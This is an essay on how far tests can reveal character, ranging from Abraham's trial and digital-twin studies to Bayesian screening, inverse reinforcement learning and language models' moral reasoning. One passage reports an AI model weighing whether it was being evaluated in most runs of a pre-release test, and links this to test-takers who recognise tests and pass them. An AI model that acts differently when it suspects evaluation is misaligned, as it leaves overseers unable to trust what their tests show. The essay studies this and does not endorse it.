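In Genesis 22, God commands Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Abraham travels for three days, builds an altar and ties Isaac up, but an angel stops him and says, "Now I know that you fear God." Under the definition of virtue testing, God is the tester, and the wrong act that Abraham has an opportunity to commit is disobedience. A reader who believes that killing a child is wrong whoever commands it could conclude that Abraham should have refused, and so failed the test by obeying.

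Even readers who accept God's standard may wonder why God tested Abraham. If tests are for finding something out, and God already knew what Abraham would do, the ordeal seems cruel and pointless. In his *Guide for the Perplexed* (1904 translation), the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides considers the doctrine of trials more open to objection than anything else in Scripture. He denies that God tests people to find something out. When Scripture speaks of a trial "to know" whether people love God, he takes it to mean "that all people may know". On his reading, Abraham's trial taught others how far the fear of God should go.

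Maimonides says the three-day journey shows that Abraham had time to think. If he had raised the knife as soon as he heard the command, he might have acted out of confusion. Maimonides adds that Abraham's consent shows that prophets have no doubt about what they see in their visions, since nobody would do something so unnatural because of a dream they doubted.

But a demonstration needs an audience, and Maimonides observes that only God, Abraham and Isaac were present. His answer depends on people who heard about the event later, since Abraham had won followers for his beliefs and people could learn from his actions too. One might object that an invented story would have taught the same lesson without putting a real father and son through the test. A defender could reply that only a real case proves that a human being is capable of such obedience.

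This kind of answer is much older than Maimonides. In *["Now I know" and Divine Omniscience]*, the biblical scholar Kugel recounts that in the book of Jubilees, written around 200 BCE, a Satan-like angel challenges God to test Abraham, as in Job. God agrees because he knows how it will turn out. Ancient Hebrew was written without vowels, so the word for "I know" could also be read as "I have made known". Another ancient explanation is that the angel, who was not omniscient, was the one who had just found out.

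Moses ben Nahman, a thirteenth-century rabbi also known as Nahmanides or Ramban, gives a rival answer. In *Ramban on Genesis*, he argues that God's command was a trial for Abraham because Abraham was free to obey or refuse. He says God gave the command to turn something potential into something actual, so that Abraham could be rewarded for a good deed and not only for a good thought. In a comment on "now I know" that appears alongside *Rashi on Genesis*, Ramban says Abraham's fear of God had been latent until then. On this view, the test achieves something even if nobody learns anything from it, because Abraham has now done what he was previously only disposed to do.

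Ramban adds that God tests only the righteous, since the wicked would not obey and all trials are for the good of the person tested. Such a test cannot sort good people from bad, because the tester has already sorted them, so it would be of no use to Plato's elders. Maimonides would reject it because he denies that God makes people suffer to increase their reward.

### Machines that predict individuals

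If the overseer had a model of Anna that could predict her conduct almost perfectly, the overseer would learn nothing by planting the file. It could skip examinations and predict directly what she would do with the dangerous machine.

Maimonides's reason for testing might still apply, because the government may not want to reject a candidate because of a forecast it cannot check. Other people could verify that Anna used the answers, provided the overseer was not the only one with access to the records. Ramban's reason would count against the test, since the overseer would be turning what was only a disposition to cheat into a deed for which people could blame Anna. Ramban's God avoids this by testing only people who will pass.

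Existing systems are far from predicting people perfectly. Researchers have tried to simulate named individuals, or build "digital twins" of them, by giving a language model a lot of information about one person and asking it to answer as that person would. In the best-known attempt, Park and colleagues simulated the 1,052 people their AI had interviewed. Their original result from 2024 was that the simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, with 85% accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this means the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves were when they answered the same questions again two weeks later, not that 85% of the answers matched.

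Park and colleagues have since repeated the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Given both interviews and survey answers, it matched 72.8% of people's responses. The participants matched 79.5% of their own responses when they answered again, so the model was about 92% as accurate as they were. Choosing the most common answer to each question would have matched 59.3%, so the simulations captured a good deal about the individuals.

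The simulations did much worse at predicting conduct that bears on moral character. Participants played five games for real money, in which they could share, trust, cooperate or keep more for themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations based on interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Simply predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and the participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what values they express, but not how those values translate into behaviour when incentives change. If so, an overseer that had interviewed Anna for two hours might know her opinions well and still have little idea whether she would cheat.

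To choose between candidates, the overseer also needs to know how they differ. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested whether digital twins capture such differences in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article. They built each twin from a person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across people, the twins' responses correlated with the real ones at only 0.20 on average, compared with 0.145 for twins built from only 14 demographic facts. Park's team originally reported much higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues point out that these were calculated across the questions that one person answered. A twin can do well on that measure by giving the answers that are popular with everybody.

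If both sets of answers follow a bell curve, the chance that a twin puts two randomly chosen people in the right order is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation. That chance is about 56% for a correlation of 0.20 and about 55% for the demographic twins, compared with 50% for random guessing. Peng and colleagues also found lower correlations on questions where one answer was more socially desirable, and some evidence that the twins leaned towards that answer. This is a serious weakness for judging honesty, where the desirable answer is usually obvious.

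A model can predict a group's average accurately and still predict its individual members poorly. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that randomly shuffling simulated answers among the participants would leave the group's average unchanged, even though the answers would no longer belong to the right people. In their own evaluations, digital twins could reproduce the average effects of experiments while providing little information about which individuals differed from the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with predictions of personality, where models with a low average error often made predictions close to those they would have made for anyone.

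Training a model for the task improves its predictions. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained on records from a large number of people. Chiron predicted individuals' responses with an average accuracy of 0.504 across 29 domains, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models. Its estimates of people's psychological traits correlated with their self-reports at 0.39, which by the same formula would put two people in the right order about 63% of the time. However, most of these predictions concern questionnaire answers and facts about people who wrote online, not what people do when they have a chance to cheat.

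At this level of accuracy, the overseer can still learn from what the candidates do, so it does not face the puzzle of the omniscient tester. Testing would still be necessary even with a much better model. Park's team needed results from real people playing for real money to discover that their simulations failed at the games. Similarly, somebody would have to observe real people who think nobody is watching to find out whether a model can predict which of them will cheat.

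## What conduct in a test can reveal

Anna failed the overseer's test by using the model answers. The probability that she would also abuse her power over the dangerous machine depends on what share of would-be abusers fail the test, what share of other people fail it, and how common would-be abusers are. Bayes's rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines these figures.

### What one test is worth

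Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of applicants for such a post would abuse it, and that 80% of them fail the test. Suppose 10% of everyone else also fails, perhaps because some mistake the file for revision notes and others give in to a moment of panic. With 1,000 applicants, these rates give the following results.

| | Fail | Pass | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would abuse power | 40 | 10 | 50 |
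| Would not | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All applicants | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

About 30% of the people who fail (40 of 135) would abuse power, compared with about 1.2% of those who pass (10 of 865).

Anna's failure is evidence against her. Abusers are eight times as likely as other people to fail, so her failure raises the odds that she is an abuser from 1:19 to 8:19. She is still probably a false fail, someone who fails the test but would have done no harm.

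This test could work fairly well for a government that only wants to fill the post. Choosing among the people who passed cuts the risk of appointing an abuser from 5% to 1.2%, and excludes only a tenth of the harmless applicants. The test is much less suitable for exposing abusers, because about 70% of the people exposed would be harmless.

If half of the abusers who would have failed realise that the file is a test and leave it alone, only 20 abusers fail, alongside the same 95 harmless people. The chance that someone who fails is an abuser then drops to 20/115, or about 17%. The number of abusers who pass rises from 10 to 30, so the chance that someone who passes is an abuser rises to 30/885, or about 3.4%. Choosing among those who passed is still safer than choosing at random, but most of the benefit is lost.

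### From one act to many

A single act is weak evidence of character because so much else affects it. Anna may have slept badly or misread the instructions. Over many occasions such accidents tend to cancel out, while a lasting disposition keeps influencing conduct in the same direction. If Anna fails a second test, her odds rise eightfold again, to 64 to 19, or a probability of 77%. A third failure would raise it to 96%.

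These figures hold only if the accidents affecting one result are unrelated to those affecting the next. If Anna panics in examinations and the overseer plants another examination file a week later, a second failure adds little evidence to the first. The overseer would learn more by testing her in a different setting, but it would then need to know how strongly honesty in one setting correlates with honesty in another.

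The best-known attempt to find out whether conduct in a test reveals a general trait is Hartshorne and May's study of American schoolchildren in the 1920s. *Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge* (Croom, 2015) describes its design. Hartshorne and May gave 33 behavioural tests of honesty, altruism and self-control to 10,865 children from 23 communities, most of them in the fifth to eighth grades. The tests took place in class, at home, at play and in athletics. The researchers also collected ratings of each child's reputation among teachers and classmates. They reasoned that if children had general traits, those who did well on one test should do well on the others.

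In Hartshorne and May's tests of children, the correlation between any two tests averaged about 0.20, and Croom gives 0.23 for the tests of altruism. Situationists treat these low correlations as evidence against global traits. Croom objects that they are low partly because they compare single tests, whose results depend heavily on chance. When Hartshorne and May combined five tests into a battery, the correlations rose to between about 0.5 and 0.6. The children's total scores for helping others also correlated at 0.61 with their reputations.

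Psychologists can predict this kind of improvement with the Spearman–Brown formula. If *r* is the average correlation between two single tests, and a tester adds up the results of *k* tests, the reliability of the total is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Reliability here is the expected correlation between people's totals on these *k* tests and their totals on another *k* tests of the same kind. For ten tests and a correlation of 0.23, the formula gives 2.3/3.07, or about 0.75. The table shows how reliability grows with *k* for both of Croom's figures.

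| Number of tests | Reliability if *r* = 0.20 | Reliability if *r* = 0.23 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Combining twenty weak tests can therefore produce a strong one. Croom adds that Hartshorne and May studied only children, and that adults tend to behave more consistently. If so, an overseer testing adults might need fewer than twenty tests.

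However, a reliable total predicts another total much better than it predicts what someone will do on one particular occasion. Under the same assumptions, with *r* at 0.23, a person's total on ten tests would correlate with their conduct on one further occasion at only 0.42, and their total on twenty tests at 0.44. No number of tests could raise the correlation above 0.48, the square root of 0.23, because conduct on the next occasion also depends on chance circumstances that earlier tests can't predict. If scores follow a bell curve, one test correctly predicts which of two people will behave better on the next occasion about 57% of the time, ten tests about 64%, and an unlimited number only 66%.

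A long series of tests can give a good estimate of the new controller's average conduct, which matters most if the government is worried about years of small abuses, such as favours for friends and hidden mistakes. The same tests are much less informative if the worry is a single catastrophic decision.

### Temptations that are too rare to sample

The Spearman–Brown formula also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations that matter. In course notes on statistics for psychologists, Newsom compares measurement to throwing darts. Throws that land close together are reliable, but they can all miss the target. Twenty tests with examination files might measure honesty in examinations almost perfectly but reveal little about how anyone would behave at the controls.

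Formulas of this kind can also mislead when the same disturbance affects every measurement. Spearman (1910), discussing a related correction, accepted that it was valid only if measurement errors were uncorrelated. He thought this assumption was "far from carrying conviction" in advance of any evidence. Suppose some candidates are good at recognising tests. They will do well in all twenty tests, and their consistency will look just like honesty to the overseer.

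The situations the government cares about most are the hardest to sample. Tests have to use temptations that the tester is able to offer and can decently use. In *Dataset of cheating in childhood*, whose tests derive from Hartshorne and May's, children had six opportunities to cheat, in mathematics, general knowledge and motor skills. The prizes were gold stars and an A grade. An overseer could offer an adult much more, but it could not offer real control of the dangerous machine without creating the danger it wanted to avoid.

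Suppose everyone has a price at which their honesty gives way, and Carla's is $10,000 while David's is $10 million. If no test offers more than $1,000, both will pass every time, and even a thousand tests won't reveal the difference between them. The overseer can't solve this by measuring how well people's responses to small temptations predict their responses to enormous ones, because hardly anyone has faced a temptation like the machine. The few historical figures who came close were far from a random sample, and none of them had taken Hartshorne and May's tests beforehand.

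Small tests may be especially misleading about ambitious people. A candidate who wants the machine in order to seize power has a strong reason to be honest about expenses, examination files and lost wallets until they are appointed, because forgoing these small gains protects their chance of getting the machine.

The error can also go the other way. *Intuition or Deliberation?* describes an experiment in which adolescents with a weaker tendency to be honest cheated more than the others, but adolescents also cheated less when their cheating had a victim. Anna may have seen the model answers as a victimless shortcut. If so, the test might exaggerate the risk that she would use a machine to hurt people.

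### The right act for the wrong reason

Ben did not open the file because he was afraid of being caught. That fear will restrain him only as long as someone can catch him, and whoever controls the machine may be able to prevent that.

People also do wrong for reasons that are at least partly good. *Children Cheat to Return a Favor* reports that children aged five to eight condemned cheating, even when it was meant to benefit someone else. Yet in a guessing game, they were more willing to cheat for a person who had shared something valuable with them than for one who had not. A die-rolling game showed no clear difference, so the finding is not very secure. If it is right, a test could record a child as dishonest for cheating out of gratitude.

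Adults may do something similar. *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* found that some people who score high in the personality trait of honesty-humility lied about a result to make the outcome more equal for the other player. The effect did not fully replicate on a second online platform. Still, an overseer that counted lies would mark these people down for lying to share fairly, while one that judged mainly on fairness might promote them.

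The overseer can investigate a motive by changing a single feature of the situation and seeing whether the conduct changes. For example, the overseer could give Ben and David a second opportunity to open the file when the logs seem to be switched off. If Ben opens it and David does not, that supports the view that only Ben was afraid of being caught. To test whether Carla reported the leak to damage a rival, the overseer could arrange another leak that gives no rival an advantage. If she doesn't report it, spite or self-interest becomes a more plausible explanation of her first report.

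This method is slow because each motive that might explain the conduct needs its own comparison. David's motive might be honesty, but it might also be laziness, confidence that he would pass without help, or dislike of the person he believed had leaked the answers. A tester can design comparisons only for the explanations it has thought of, and both people and language models can overlook the right one. A comparison also works only if the target believes the change is real, so Ben has to believe that the logs are off.

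### Conduct under suspicion

Watching people changes what they do. Time magazine described tests that May gave to 245 children at a public school in Manhattan. When teachers watched so closely that cheating was practically impossible, 3% of the children still cheated. When the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, the cheaters passed notes. An observer who had seen only the closely watched class would have thought that nearly all the children were honest.

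Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by making it impossible to find out who cheated. Suppose 100 people each toss a coin in private and win money if they report heads. About 50 would get heads by chance, so if 70 report it, about 20 lied. Nobody can tell which 20, so the participants have little reason to behave for the sake of an observer. *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* has a similar limit, since its measures reveal cheating in a group but not in an individual.

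That does not help an overseer choose between Ben and David. The overseer needs to know what each of them did, but a person as cautious as Ben acts differently if he thinks it could find out. The overseer can avoid this only by deceiving Ben, recording him while convincing him that nobody could be.

Deception does not always work, even in psychology experiments. The experiment in which people in a hurry tended to walk past a man in apparent distress had 47 participants, all students at a theological seminary. The experimenters excluded four of them from the analysis because they had been suspicious of the situation (Croom 2014, *Vindicating virtue*). An experimenter can do this and still learn about people in general, but an overseer cannot exclude a suspicious candidate, who may be the one it has to assess. A candidate who wants to pass also has good reason to hide any suspicion. People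 who test AI models face the same problem. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

Setting more tests does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Suppose that 20 of the 50 abusers among the 1,000 applicants recognise every test, and that the other 30 each have a two-in-three chance of failing any given test. On a single test, 20 abusers fail and 30 pass, as before. The overseer now sets ten tests and keeps only the applicants who pass them all. A harmless applicant has a 90% chance of passing each test, so if lapses are independent, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of harmless applicants will pass all ten.

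After ten tests, 331 harmless applicants remain, along with the 20 abusers who recognise tests. Almost none of the other 30 abusers pass. Abusers make up 5.7% of the remaining candidates, compared with 5% at the start, so the overseer would have done slightly better by picking one of the original applicants at random.

A more forgiving rule works better. If the overseer allows each applicant up to three failures, almost 99% of the harmless people stay in, and abusers make up about 2.1% of those who remain. But further tests can hardly reduce this figure, because the 20 skilled abusers will pass them all. To do better, the overseer would have to set tests that these abusers do not recognise as tests.

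Judging character this way becomes harder once people know that the overseer tests them. After hearing what happened to Anna, future candidates will wonder whether every misplaced file or unlocked door is a test. A government might welcome this, because people will behave well wherever they suspect a test. But everybody will then act like Ben, so the overseer will find it harder to tell who would behave well without that suspicion.

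### From conduct to values

Suppose the overseer overcame all of these difficulties, and could watch David in every possible situation without his knowing and predict everything he would ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that it still would not know what he values unless it also made assumptions that no observation of David could supply.

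Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing it might do in each situation, and the machine learns to act so that its total is high. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to estimate the reward function from the behaviour. When the behaviour is a person's, the reward function represents what that person values.

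People do not always act in ways that serve their values. They forget things, misjudge risks and give in to impulses. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore describe a person by two components. One is a reward function *R*. The other is a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into conduct and includes all of the person's rationality and irrationality. The person's conduct in every situation, called a policy and written π, is the result of applying the planner to the reward function:

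*p*(*R*) = π.

An observer sees only the conduct, π, and must infer both the planner, *p*, and the reward function, *R*. This is a little like trying to identify two numbers knowing only that they add up to ten. Any reward function is compatible with the observed conduct, because one can always define a planner that produces that conduct regardless of the reward function.

Suppose David finds a wallet in the street and returns it to its owner with the money still inside. At least four explanations fit.

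| What David values | How he chooses | What he does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The owner getting the money back | He does what best serves his values | Returns the wallet |
| Nothing at all | He follows a fixed routine, whatever he values | Returns the wallet |
| Doing precisely the things he does, each for its own sake | He does whatever he values most at that moment | Returns the wallet |
| The owner losing the money | He does what worst serves his values | Returns the wallet |

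The last explanation is arithmetically consistent, though it sounds absurd. If returning the wallet is worth 1 and keeping it is worth −1, a David who always picks the higher number returns it. If returning it is instead worth −1 and keeping it is worth 1, a David who always picks the lower number also returns it. The two changes cancel out here and in every other situation. If David also hands in umbrellas, refuses bribes and visits the sick, so does the malevolent David who always defeats his own aims.

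No new situation can separate the four explanations in the table, because each predicts the same conduct in every situation. Ordinary uncertainty about why someone returned a wallet is different. David might have hoped for a reward or wanted to impress a friend who was with him. A tester can check those explanations by arranging for him to find a wallet when he is alone and the owner is plainly too poor to reward him.

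### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out, and they find that this does not favour the sensible explanation. By this measure, Occam's razor does not rule out a David who wants to do harm and fails every time.

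Any program that explains David's conduct must contain enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter than a description of the conduct. The second explanation in the table is such a description plus the statement that David values nothing, and the third is almost as short, so both are close to the shortest possible. The fourth is the sensible explanation with two minus signs added, which makes it only trivially longer.

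The sensible explanation probably needs more detail, because it has to specify which parts of David's conduct express his values, which are mistakes, and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects people's decisions. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and biases would have to include many such details.

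This part of their argument is less secure than the rest. They prove that some bizarre explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, but they only conjecture that the sensible one is more complicated. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. But even if the conjecture is false, the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one in any reasonable language, so an observer cannot use simplicity to determine whether David is kind or cruel.

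People can sometimes know what others want. They judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. For example, most of us assume that people do not systematically defeat their own aims, and that alone is enough to dismiss the reversed David.

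David couldn't resolve the question by telling the overseer what he values, because what he says is also part of his conduct, and the reversed David would say that he wanted to help. The theorem is about conduct alone, so it doesn't rule out learning what he values by looking inside his brain. But somebody would still have to decide which processes in the brain count as wanting something and which merely interfere.

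### Choosing the situations

If the overseer assumes that people act rationally on their values, its power to design situations becomes a great advantage. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows how large this advantage can be. It supposes that a person's values stay the same from task to task, and that each task adds a known reward of its own. A driver, for instance, values courtesy equally on every journey, while the reward for parking in a particular space belongs to one task.

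A single task cannot settle what a person's values are, because infinitely many sets of values would lead to the same behaviour in it, but a well-chosen series of tasks can. Suppose Ben values returning lost property at somewhere between $0 and $1,000, and the overseer wants to find the figure. It first leaves a wallet containing $500 where he will find it. If he returns it, the figure is above $500, so the next wallet contains $750. If he keeps that one, the figure is between $500 and $750, so the third contains $625. Each wallet halves the range. After seven wallets the range is about $8 wide, and making it ten times narrower would take only three or four more.

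Amin and colleagues' algorithm does this for all of a person's values at once, because each demonstration shows what the person would do from every possible starting point. The number of demonstrations it needs grows only with the logarithm of the precision. The only thing it cannot determine is a constant added equally to every value, which doesn't affect behavior.

An observer who has to wait for situations to arise has no such guarantee. David might go years without finding a wallet, and watching him take the same route to work every day would teach the observer nothing new. In that case, Amin and colleagues can still limit how often their learner seriously misjudges what the person would do, but they cannot promise that it will ever identify the person's values. This is a good argument for testing people rather than only observing them.

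However, the method works only if its assumptions hold. The first is that the person always does what is best by their own values. If Ben is distracted and keeps the first wallet by mistake, the overseer will look for his figure below $500 and never test higher amounts. If his true figure is $600, he will return every later wallet, and the estimate will rise towards $500 but no further. Repeating some of the tests could catch such mistakes, but not a bias that affects Ben every time.

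Two hypothetical versions of Anna differ in how much they value fair play. The first values it at 6 units, but any advantage in front of her feels three times as large as she would judge it on reflection. The second values it at only 2 units and judges advantages accurately. The first cheats when three times the advantage is greater than 6, which means she cheats whenever the advantage is greater than 2, just as the second does. A tester using the halving procedure would quickly find the threshold of 2 and conclude that Anna cares little about fairness. That would be wrong about the first Anna, who cares a good deal about fairness but is weak-willed.

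The difference matters a lot for judging Anna's character and affects what might help her, but it doesn't matter for predicting whether she will cheat in a similar situation. The first Anna might be glad if somebody locked the file away, while the second would be annoyed. An overseer could use these reactions to tell them apart, but only by assuming that a request to lock the file away expresses Anna's values better than her cheating does.

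The second assumption is that the tester knows what each task is worth to the person. Someone in debt values $500 more than someone rich does, so two people who care equally about returning property may have very different thresholds. Seven lost wallets in a row would also make most people suspicious. If Ben suspects a test, he has another reason to return the wallet, because doing so might win him control of the machine. The overseer will then think that he values honesty more than he does.

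Later mathematical work relaxes the requirement of perfect rationality. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that if people choose somewhat randomly but favour better options over worse ones, an observer can recover their values, up to a constant, by watching them in two sufficiently different environments or with two different degrees of patience about future rewards. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for when a set of environments is different enough, which a tester could check in advance. Both results still assume that a person's errors take a specific form, which allows for occasional random slips but not for someone always being more impulsive than they would like to be.

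The overseer could also ask people about their values and choose each question based on their earlier answers, an approach called active learning. It might ask Carla whether she would break a promise to save a stranger an hour of pain, and then raise or lower the amount of pain until she changed her mind. This would be cheaper than leaving wallets around and would not require deception. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on something as trivial as the order of the questions. In active learning the order depends on the answers, so one careless reply could change which questions Carla is asked next and how she answers them. Two people who started with the same values might then get different results.

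An overseer trying to tell Anna's weakness from indifference would thus need assumptions about which of her choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest starting from people's judgements of one another's irrationality, because those judgements often agree. But they also note that Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and that people within a single culture disagree about which option is rational in a given choice. The overseer's verdict on Anna would therefore depend partly on whose judgements it adopted, however many wallets and files it had used to test her.

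## The moral knowledge a tester would need

Even if the overseer knew exactly what Anna values, it would still need a standard for deciding whether what she did was wrong.

### Where the standard enters

Suppose the overseer adds a test of honesty outside the examination room. It hires an actor to play Walter, a retired instructor with a few days to live, and sends the three remaining candidates to visit him. Walter spent ten years writing a training manual, and he asks whether the department still uses it. The candidates all know the department replaced it a month after he left.

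Carla gently tells him the truth. David says new recruits read it every day. Ben truthfully says that he still has his own copy and lets Walter draw the wrong conclusion.

| | Never say anything false | Never deceive anyone | Never cause pain that helps nobody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carla | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| David | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Ben | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Each of these standards has serious defenders. Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. Someone who objects to all deception would add that Ben misled Walter as surely as David did. A nurse who has sat with many dying people might think that Carla hurt Walter for no reason, since he had no time left to act on the truth. Someone could write a more sophisticated standard that includes all three concerns, but they would still have to decide which one to override in Walter's case.

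The overseer had already relied on a standard when it chose the situation. It treated Walter's question as a test of honesty. Another tester might have used the same visit to test compassion, and a third might have thought that how people treat the dying has nothing to do with a dangerous machine.

The overseer also needs a standard to weigh excuses. Suppose Anna used the leaked answers because she had heard, wrongly, that all the other candidates had them. She had also been up two nights with her sick father. With enough data, the overseer could establish exactly what she believed and how tired she was. It would still have to decide how far a false belief or exhaustion excuses cheating, and more data about Anna would not help with that.

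### Can anyone write the standard down?

Aristotle doubted that virtue could be judged by a standard written down before the test and applied to everyone. He says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that the good person sees the truth in each kind of case and is, in a way, the measure of it. He also compares a ruling that fits the facts to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

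The philosopher John McDowell developed this idea in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). On his account, a kind person is reliably sensitive to what kindness requires, and no set of rules could replace that sensitivity. However carefully someone writes the rules, applying them mechanically will eventually seem wrong in some case, even to their author. Philosophers call this the uncodifiability of virtue. McDowell was not writing about machines, but his view suggests an argument against the overseer.

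1. No set of rules captures how to apply words like "honest" and "kind" in every case.
2. Only someone who shares the outlook of people who use these words well can apply them correctly to new cases.
3. A machine does not share that outlook.
4. So a machine cannot mark a test of character.

Attempts to write a rule for Walter's case support the claim about rules. "Never say what you believe is false" forbids bluffing at poker. Adding "unless the lie spares someone pain and harms nobody" permits David's answer, but also seems to let a husband deny an affair that his wife will never discover. A defender of the rule might reply that the lie harms her anyway. But then the rule depends on what counts as harm, and deciding that takes the kind of judgement the rule was meant to replace.

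The overseer could give the tester a rule for a single situation, such as "fail anyone who uses the answers", without writing rules for the whole of virtue. The rule would work until somebody had a good excuse that the overseer had not foreseen.

The claim about rules may also be true without counting much against modern AI. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar agrees that nobody can list in advance the rules for every situation an AI agent will meet. He concludes that such agents need moral competence, the ability to recognise, understand and act on moral reasons. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a language model until it responds to examples in the desired way. The model does not decide what is kind by looking up rules, and nobody could state the result of its training as a list of rules, any more than they could for a kind person's brain.

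Training does use codes and scores, however. *Governing AI through character*, which examines public texts from the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "moral compression" for turning people's varied and conflicting moral views into a portable principle, trait label or score. If half the people who rated David's answer thought it dishonest and half thought it kind, an average score would hide the disagreement.

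To support the claim about sharing an outlook, McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learning to add two gets everything right up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and insists that this continues the series in the same way. The earlier examples fit the pupil's rule as well as the teacher's. McDowell thinks people agree about how to continue because they share a sense of what matters and what resembles what, not because of the examples alone. Similarly, a machine could agree with people about a million uses of the word "honest" and then disagree with them about Walter.

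But understanding an outlook without sharing it may be enough. A historian can learn which remarks Victorians would have called improper, including remarks that no Victorian ever made, without disapproving of them. McDowell later weakened the requirement in a way that allows for this, requiring only that an outsider try to make sense of what the insiders admire.

One reply to the claim about machines is that language models learn moral words from use, much as children do. A child learns the word "kind" without being given a definition, and a model is trained on its use in novels, court reports, advice columns and family quarrels. Lazar thinks that models acquire some deep moral understanding just by learning to predict such text. But children also get hurt, feel ashamed and come to care about other people, and a judge of character may likewise need to care about the standard it applies. To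 mark a test correctly, though, a machine only has to apply moral words to new cases as a competent person would, and researchers can check whether it does.

A model may also have learned too many moral outlooks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a concern that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and lack a stable one of their own. An overseer with this problem could pass both Carla and David by judging her by Kant's standard and him by the nurse's, or fail them both by swapping the standards.

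### How language models handle moral cases

In *Discerning What Matters* (2026), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues compared six language models from 2024 and 2025 with people who had no training in philosophy. Both groups read short moral scenarios and had to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Other members of the public then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one.

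The first experiment used 12 published scenarios and 590 raters. Raters judged four of the six models better than the lay people at picking out the relevant features, and no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any question. The second experiment used 12 new scenarios and 586 raters. The researchers started from unpublished everyday stories and removed morally loaded wording, so that the relevant features were mixed in with irrelevant details. Three models did worse than the lay people at picking out the relevant features, and the other three did about as well as them.

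Kilov and colleagues report these results as log-odds, which can be converted into the chance of winning a comparison. GPT-4o, the best model at picking out features in the first experiment, would beat the lay answer about 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the worst in the second, would win about 41% of the time. These differences are moderate. The lay people also had an advantage, because four to six people answered each scenario in the first experiment and the researchers entered only the best answer. They chose the human answers in the second experiment in a similar way. Each experiment had only 12 scenarios, so a few unusual ones could have made a large difference.

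Newer models seem to cope better with irrelevant detail. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, gave eight of them 1,000 scenarios in plain form and with distractions such as an emotional story, pointless details or an unrelated conversation. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features, then used software to measure how similar in meaning the lists for the plain and distracting versions were. Average similarity was 0.80 to 0.86 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated scenarios. A much smaller and older model scored close to the level for unrelated scenarios in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

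This suggests that distractions did not mislead the newer models. It doesn't show that they listed the right features, since a model could make the same mistake with and without the distraction. The study also did not compare the models with people, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

In another test, MoReBench, philosophers wrote marking schemes for moral dilemmas, with 10 to 30 points each, and a language model checked how many of these points other models' answers covered. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this was unfair to the models, because nobody had asked them to cover everything a marking scheme would. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, three leading models' ordinary answers scored between 68% and 72%. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write marking schemes instead, the models' schemes captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of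 what the philosophers had included.

The models are evidently good at identifying which considerations bear on a dilemma. But four small models did almost as well, at 81.2% to 86.2%, even though their ordinary answers scored below 60%, so it is doubtful that the measure reflects skill in judging a case. A marking scheme can list both Walter's right to the truth and his peace of mind without ranking them, but the overseer has to rank them before it can mark David.

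Lazar concludes that reasoning well about single written cases is "either solved or solvable" for language models. He also says that models beat people, including philosophers, at identifying morally relevant features. The experiments in *Discerning What Matters* do not support this second claim. Philosophers took part only in the second experiment, where they identified these features about as well as lay people did, and no model did significantly better than the lay people.

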